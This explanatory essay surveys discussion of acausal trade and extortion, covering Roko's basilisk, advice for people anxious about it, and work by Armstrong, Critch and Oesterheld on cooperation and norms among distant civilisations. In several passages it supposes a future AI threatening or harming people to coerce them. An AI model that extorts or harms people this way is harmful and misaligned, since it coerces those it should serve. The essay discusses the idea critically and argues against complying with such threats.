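Someone who has only read about the basilisk hasn't agreed to anything in any sense that matters, though she may worry that she has. As with any distant party, the AI's plans can influence her only if her estimate of those plans depends on what they really are and she acts on that estimate. Reading the argument doesn't make her estimate depend on the AI, because the post would contain the same words whatever any future AI was like. If she changed her behaviour after reading it, she would be responding to the post, not to an AI. Horosphere drew a similar distinction when a commenter asked whether acausal blackmail was already happening to specific people. Horosphere replied that some people are trying to appease the basilisk, whether or not it exists, but didn't claim to know that an AI is targeting anyone.

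A person can also understand a decision theory in great depth without acting on it, as another commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* pointed out. A philosopher can explain exactly why an updateless agent would pay Omega $100, then refuse to pay it herself. Similarly, someone can follow every step of Roko's argument, find it hard to refute, and not change how she spends her time or money.

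A threatener benefits from what people do, so someone who only lies awake worrying about the basilisk has not complied with it or benefited it. A human in this position withholds consent by living as she would have if she had never heard of the idea. She doesn't need to win the argument, forget it or promise never to give in.

Time already spent thinking about the basilisk doesn't commit a person to anything, though Horosphere fears that someone can think about it so much that it is too late to back out. Thinking about it for longer could make somebody more likely to comply, and that would be a good reason to stop. But if a person has thought about it for a year and still does nothing it wants, the basilisk has no more to gain by threatening her than by threatening somebody who dismissed the idea at once.

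An AI might still harm people for reasons of its own, such as indifference to them or a liking for cruelty. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone has read Roko's post, and obeying an imagined threat wouldn't protect anyone from it.

### Advice for distressed readers

LessWrong's moderators hear from a frightened new user about once a month, according to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. Explanations seldom help for long, because the person soon thinks of an exception that nobody has addressed. The post suggests that many of these people are caught in a loop in which looking for reassurance keeps the anxiety going. Its advice is mostly ordinary:

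- Find something else that is interesting to think about, and get some fresh air.
- Look after sleep, exercise, meals and time with friends. Someone who finds exercise difficult could start with a ten-minute walk.
- Ask a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on.
- See a therapist, or ask a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent.

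A commenter added that the therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety about it.

The author calls these suggestions first guesses, and hadn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But the author knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously, aren't worried about extortion, and get on with their lives.

The post also argues that if thinking about acausal extortion is dangerous, people shouldn't do it, and if it isn't dangerous, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This may not calm someone who is already anxious, since it gives her a reason to fear her own thoughts. It would be better to tell her that she can stop because she is unlikely to learn anything useful by thinking about it more. One commenter made a similar point about important questions that nobody yet knows how to tackle. It makes sense to stop when a person can't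 find out more with reasonable effort, even if she doesn't feel that she knows enough.

Some people would rather deal with their fear by helping to solve the underlying theory. The author compares this to wanting to text an ex at 2 a.m. soon after a break-up. It might be a good idea eventually, but probably only once the person no longer wants to do it so badly.

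## What changes when there are many distant parties

Most of the cases so far pair one target with one distant party that knows a lot about it, such as Omega predicting a player or a blackmailer studying a victim. But a universe large enough to contain agents who can never contact each other probably contains a great many of them, and none will have heard of any particular target.

### What a distant party can know about one agent

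Armstrong's *Acausal trade: being unusual* (2017) starts from how little these agents know about each other. At most, a distant party has a statistical picture of the universe, including how often life evolves, and the results of some simulations. An unusual agent can't tell distant parties that she is unusual, so they will treat her as they treat others of her kind.

Armstrong imagines a group of humans who all want the same things, one of whom will decide for everybody. By coincidence, the person chosen makes decisions in a way unconnected to how the others do. She can refuse to trade with distant agents without changing how they deal with humanity. If her goals differ from everyone else's, she has even less reason to trade, because she gains almost nothing from it. But the group can't plan to benefit from this. If it deliberately chose an unusual leader, unusual leaders would be typical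 of such groups, and the statistics would reflect that.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose that complying costs an agent 50, and that a distant party will destroy something worth 1,000 to her if her kind mostly refuses. She then loses:

| | Her kind mostly complies | Her kind mostly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She complies | 50 | 1,050 |
| She refuses | 0 | 1,000 |

Refusing leaves her 50 better off in either column, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem always leaves the player $1,000 better off. Her refusal can't cause or prevent the punishment.

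For an evidential decision theorist, refusing still matters because it is evidence about how agents like her choose. Suppose she thinks that either 90% or 10% of them comply, and that the two are equally likely. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, refusing raises her probability that most of them refuse from 50% to 90%. If she has already seen how a thousand of them chose, or knows that she decides in an unusual way, she learns almost nothing about the others from her own choice.

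With the earlier figures, a party that gained 100 from compliance and lost 20 by punishing would do better to leave a kind of agent alone if fewer than 17% of agents of that kind would comply. Refusing is therefore good news if the party chooses its targets selectively, but bad news if it punishes every kind that refuses.

An agent's consent therefore has less effect than it did when the party could predict her individually. If she isn't responsive, the party's plans still can't change what she does. But the party can't make its treatment of her depend on whether she in particular would agree.

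This conclusion weakens if the party can sort agents into very narrow kinds. A party with enormous computing power might simulate so many civilisations that some contained people much like her, although Armstrong thinks that unusual agents wouldn't be very informative in simulations either. If every agent is unusual enough and their goals differ enough, he thinks there might be no acausal trade at all.

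### From one partner to a society

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch draws a more hopeful conclusion from the large number of parties and replaces almost every part of the usual story. In that story, humans simulate an alien civilisation that is simulating humans, and so on, until the two reach a deal. For example, the humans make some beautiful paperclips, and the aliens give some animals happy lives.

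He replaces the simulations with arguments or proofs that take less computation, such as those based on Payor's lemma. He also considers many partners instead of one. It is more efficient to work out what distant civilisations value overall and produce that, because many of them will then reward it simultaneously. Having many possible partners also removes much of the doubt about whether any exist. In Armstrong's two rooms, an agent whose partner had a one in ten chance of existing could expect to gain almost nothing. But if there are 1,000 possible partners, each with an independent one in ten chance, about 100 will exist, and very probably at least 70. Paperclips are a poor choice of product, because having many partners helps only if they want some of the same things.

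Critch argues that civilisations could agree on norms as well as trades. Some trades harm outsiders, and a rule against them is as simple to write down as a trade. He thinks each civilisation has something like a vote on what the society of civilisations values or tolerates. One way to vote is by embargo, or refusing to take part in certain kinds of trade. By Armstrong's argument, though, other civilisations can't see any single vote and can only estimate how civilisations of a given kind would vote.

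Norms could arise in this way because a rule that civilisations expect most others to follow is a natural one to agree on, and agreement tends to make it more common. To find such rules, a civilisation would ask whether others who reflected on a rule in the same way would support it. Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly like this.

Wei Dai asked why this should produce norms, when each civilisation might instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome), and merge that function with everyone else's. Dai added that most of the parties might be AI systems that other civilisations built by accident and that don't share their makers' values. That would make the whole society harder to predict.

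Critch replied that merging is risky and that agents would need rules about boundaries before they could do it safely. One danger is that an agent could rewrite itself to exaggerate its preferences. Suppose two agents divide 100 units, and each agent's score is proportional to the number of units it gets. If the second agent rewrites itself to care ten times as much about every unit, it gets all 100 when they maximise the sum of their scores. Maximising the product, as in the Nash bargaining solution, gives each agent 50 whether or not the second exaggerates.

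The example supports Critch's claim that agents need some rule before they merge. It doesn't show that they would choose a rule based on consent. Dai had said only that he didn't know how to tell which outcome was more likely.

### Boundaries and consent

Critch expects respect for boundaries to be among the most widely shared norms. He defines a boundary as anything that roughly separates causes and effects in one region from those in another, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch thinks "You should find out what is in fashion and copy it" seems shallower than "You should get my consent before entering my home" because only the second norm is about respecting a boundary.

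He expects agreement about boundaries for two reasons. First, living things need boundaries to exist and function, so almost every civilisation would be familiar with them. Second, boundaries are features of the world, not matters of taste. Someone who reflects on a rule about boundaries can therefore easily imagine others reflecting on the same rule, which makes it easier for them to converge on it.

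Applied to distant parties, the norm would require civilisations to get our consent "in some fashion" before they fill our surroundings with copies of themselves or with their ideas. Consent here bears on whether influence is acceptable, rather than whether it is possible. The norm makes sense only if distant parties could affect us without our consent, just as a rule against burglary would be pointless if burglars could never get in without permission.

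Critch doesn't explain how a civilisation could get consent from people it can't contact, though on Renzo's account an accurate prediction of their state of mind might be enough. Critch urges readers to take time considering whether they want such norms to affect their judgement, so that they have a chance to reject them. He expects the norms to allow for this delay, because everyone would probably prefer rules that aren't impossibly hard to discover in the time available.

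A LessWrong user who later reviewed *Acausal normalcy* agreed that it helps to think about all the parties together, but found the importance of boundaries "far from clear" and knew of little compelling mathematics behind the idea. The reviewer suspected that human morality reflects human circumstances too closely to be a good guide to what distant civilisations approve of. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, and have a norm against them, for some reason that nobody on Earth has thought of.

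That objection seems right about the details of any shared morality. It is weaker against a norm as general as respect for boundaries, but nobody has yet derived even that norm from a model of what distant agents want.

### Cooperating with agents who have never heard of you

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which Treutlein models, is a more developed account of dealing with many parties at once. Oesterheld (2017) introduced the idea under a different name in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. This cooperation requires no simulations or replies, because an agent's helping is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will help too.

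Oesterheld illustrates it with a game for 20 people who reason alike and can't communicate. Each can either give $2 to every other player or take $5 for herself. If everyone gives, each player gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. Let *d* be how much likelier each of the others is to give if she gives. Giving is worth more than taking if

19 × 2 × *d* > 5,

so *d* must be more than about 13 percentage points. With only one other player, giving could never be worthwhile, because even a perfect match would bring her only $2. With 999 other players, a difference of just over a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. Large numbers can therefore make up for weak connections, as long as the connections are real. If *d* is zero, it makes no difference how many players there are.

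An agent doesn't have to be helped by the same agents she helps. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people, each of whom can either give $5 to the next person or take $2. Nobody can repay the person who gave to her. But if someone in the middle of the line gives, she has reason to think that the person before her, facing the same choice, gave too, so she can expect $5 instead of $2. In the same way, someone who helps a distant civilisation's goals doesn't need that civilisation to know about her or be able to do anything for her.

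Knowing more can hurt the players in the line. If they learn their positions, the first player knows that nobody comes before her, so she takes the $2. The second can work this out and takes the money too. This reasoning can spread down the whole line, but updateless players avoid the problem.

Oesterheld would limit help to agents who cooperate for this kind of reason. This limit is safe for a cooperator because it never excludes her. He thinks any narrower limit is risky, because an agent who looks for rules that exclude others for her own benefit has reason to believe that similar agents are looking for rules that exclude her.

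For the same reason, he thinks cooperators can't gain by cheating. In ordinary life, a person can profit by seeming generous because others reward what they see, but distant agents can't see what a cooperator does. If she only pretends to help, that is evidence that agents like her are pretending too, and she loses the value of their sincere help.

This argument doesn't apply to every exploiter, only to those whose choices are connected to the cooperators' choices. An unusual agent like Armstrong's can keep her resources without making others less likely to give. Cooperators also help *goals* more than individuals. If they spend resources on art because many cooperators love art, an art lover who never cooperates benefits as much as the rest. They could exclude her only if her goals were rare among cooperators.

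The cooperators also have to agree on what to aim for. Treutlein shows that they waste some of the possible gains unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. This is closer to Dai's picture of merged values than to Critch's norms, and like Dai's, it has the difficulty that somebody has to choose the weights. Treutlein argues against setting the weights implicitly by putting everyone's utility function on a common scale, and suggests that the Nash bargaining solution might be a natural point for agents to converge on.

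### Refusing threats as a norm

Many parties might also include many extortionists. One LessWrong commenter argued that this is a reason to ignore them all, because giving in to the most eager ones encourages others. The commenter compared giving in to paying the Danegeld, the tribute that English kings gave Viking raiders, who tended to come back for more.

This argument works only if few parties punish every refuser. With the earlier figures, complying became the better policy once about 3% of parties did so.

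If a target complies with indiscriminate parties and refuses the rest, every selective party that can predict this has a reason to become indiscriminate, so the target creates the threats it hoped to avoid. Other parties may also punish the target for complying, as rival basilisks might.

The commenter thought that the most extortionate agents are probably a small minority, because agents would develop norms against extortion. Such a norm would be easy to follow. In ordinary trade, each agent is tempted to keep its own resources while others give. A distant threat creates no such temptation on causal grounds, because an agent that complies loses 50 without changing how the distant party treats the agent's kind.

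Agents could go further and refuse to trade with anyone who extorts. If a deal with a cooperator gains an agent 9 units, as it did for the two traders, and a successful threat gains it 100, then losing twelve deals outweighs the gain from one threat. But the cooperators would have to know which kinds of agent make threats, and an extortionist with many victims could lose many partners and still gain overall.

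Cooperative networks would not necessarily outgrow extortionate ones, because acausal trade doesn't give anybody more resources. When a distant agent builds what a civilisation values in some unreachable region, that civilisation gets no more land, energy or computers, and it has spent some of its own. Within any one region, civilisations that give nothing away would therefore tend to grow faster. This makes the analogy with Earth weaker. Traders here often become richer than raiders, partly because every punishment costs both sides something, while cooperators all gain from dealing with each other.

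One reader of *Acausal normalcy* predicted that aggressive expansion would dominate the acausal economy, because the civilisations that grab the most resources end up controlling the most. Such a civilisation needn't practise extortion, but its success wouldn't come from respecting others' boundaries.

Cooperation can also increase cruelty. Oesterheld imagines a version of his game in which the players are 20 sadists who receive hours to torture a slave rather than dollars. If they reason alike, each should cooperate, which increases the total amount of torture. A network of extortionists could coordinate in the same way, for example by agreeing not to threaten one another.

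### Exceptions for outsiders

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch tries to work out which norms distant civilisations would converge on. He uses focal points, which are answers people choose because they expect others to choose them. For example, two friends who have to meet in Paris and can't communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch asks what a very wide range of civilisations would answer if each had to call stealing "good" or "bad" and all were trying to give the same answer.

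Critch argues that distant civilisations would say stealing is bad. Any civilisation needs stable expectations about who controls which resources, and stealing upsets them. Very different minds could find this short argument, while the case for "stealing is good" needs special assumptions. Everyone can notice this difference and expect others to notice it too. By similar reasoning, Critch thinks the focal answer is that threatening another civilisation to take over its resources is bad.

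But Critch emphasises that recognising a norm is different from following it. In one of his examples, 1% of civilisations follow a norm to some extent and the other 99% have no norm on the subject, yet the norm could still be the focal answer. He thinks violent invasions probably do happen. So even if a norm against threats is widely recognised, a target can't infer that few parties make them.

Some civilisations may also see nothing wrong with stealing from outsiders. Critch answers that they could still recognise "stealing is bad" as the focal answer, even if they didn't act on it. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a reader replied that such a civilisation would find the question unnatural. It would ask about insiders and outsiders separately, and might conclude that the focal answers are "stealing from the ingroup is bad" and "stealing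 from the outgroup is good".

A society of powerful civilisations might likewise forbid threats against members but allow them against everyone else. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* asked who would count as a member. Humans might not be advanced enough to qualify, or the way they treat animals might already have marked them as agents whom others may treat badly. The reviewer also noted that agents with little to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them.

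Oesterheld offers a partial answer to this last point. He imagines a universe in which most civilisations hide, so that none knows how powerful it is compared with the others. The leader of one civilisation comes across a much weaker one and could easily destroy it for its resources. If the leader's choice is connected to the choices of other leaders, sparing the weaker civilisation is evidence that stronger ones will spare the leader's own. This gives almost every civilisation a reason for restraint. This reason doesn't apply to a civilisation that knows it is the strongest, unless that civilisation is updateless, or to one whose choices aren't connected to those of any stronger civilisation.

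An agent that refuses all acausal dealings has a particular reason to care whom a norm protects. Under Oesterheld's rule, cooperators need not help such an agent, because it doesn't cooperate for the right kind of reason. They have no obvious reason to threaten it either, but a norm that protected only cooperators would not cover it. Critch's norm would, since a boundary is supposed to hold whether or not the agent behind it wants to trade.

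Nobody has shown which of these norms would prevail, or that any single norm would. Critch doesn't rely on them for protection. He warns that norms aren't laws of physics, and he doubts AI systems would automatically discover and obey them. When a reader objected that existing norms among distant civilisations are unlikely to affect what happens here because humans are so unprepared, Critch agreed.
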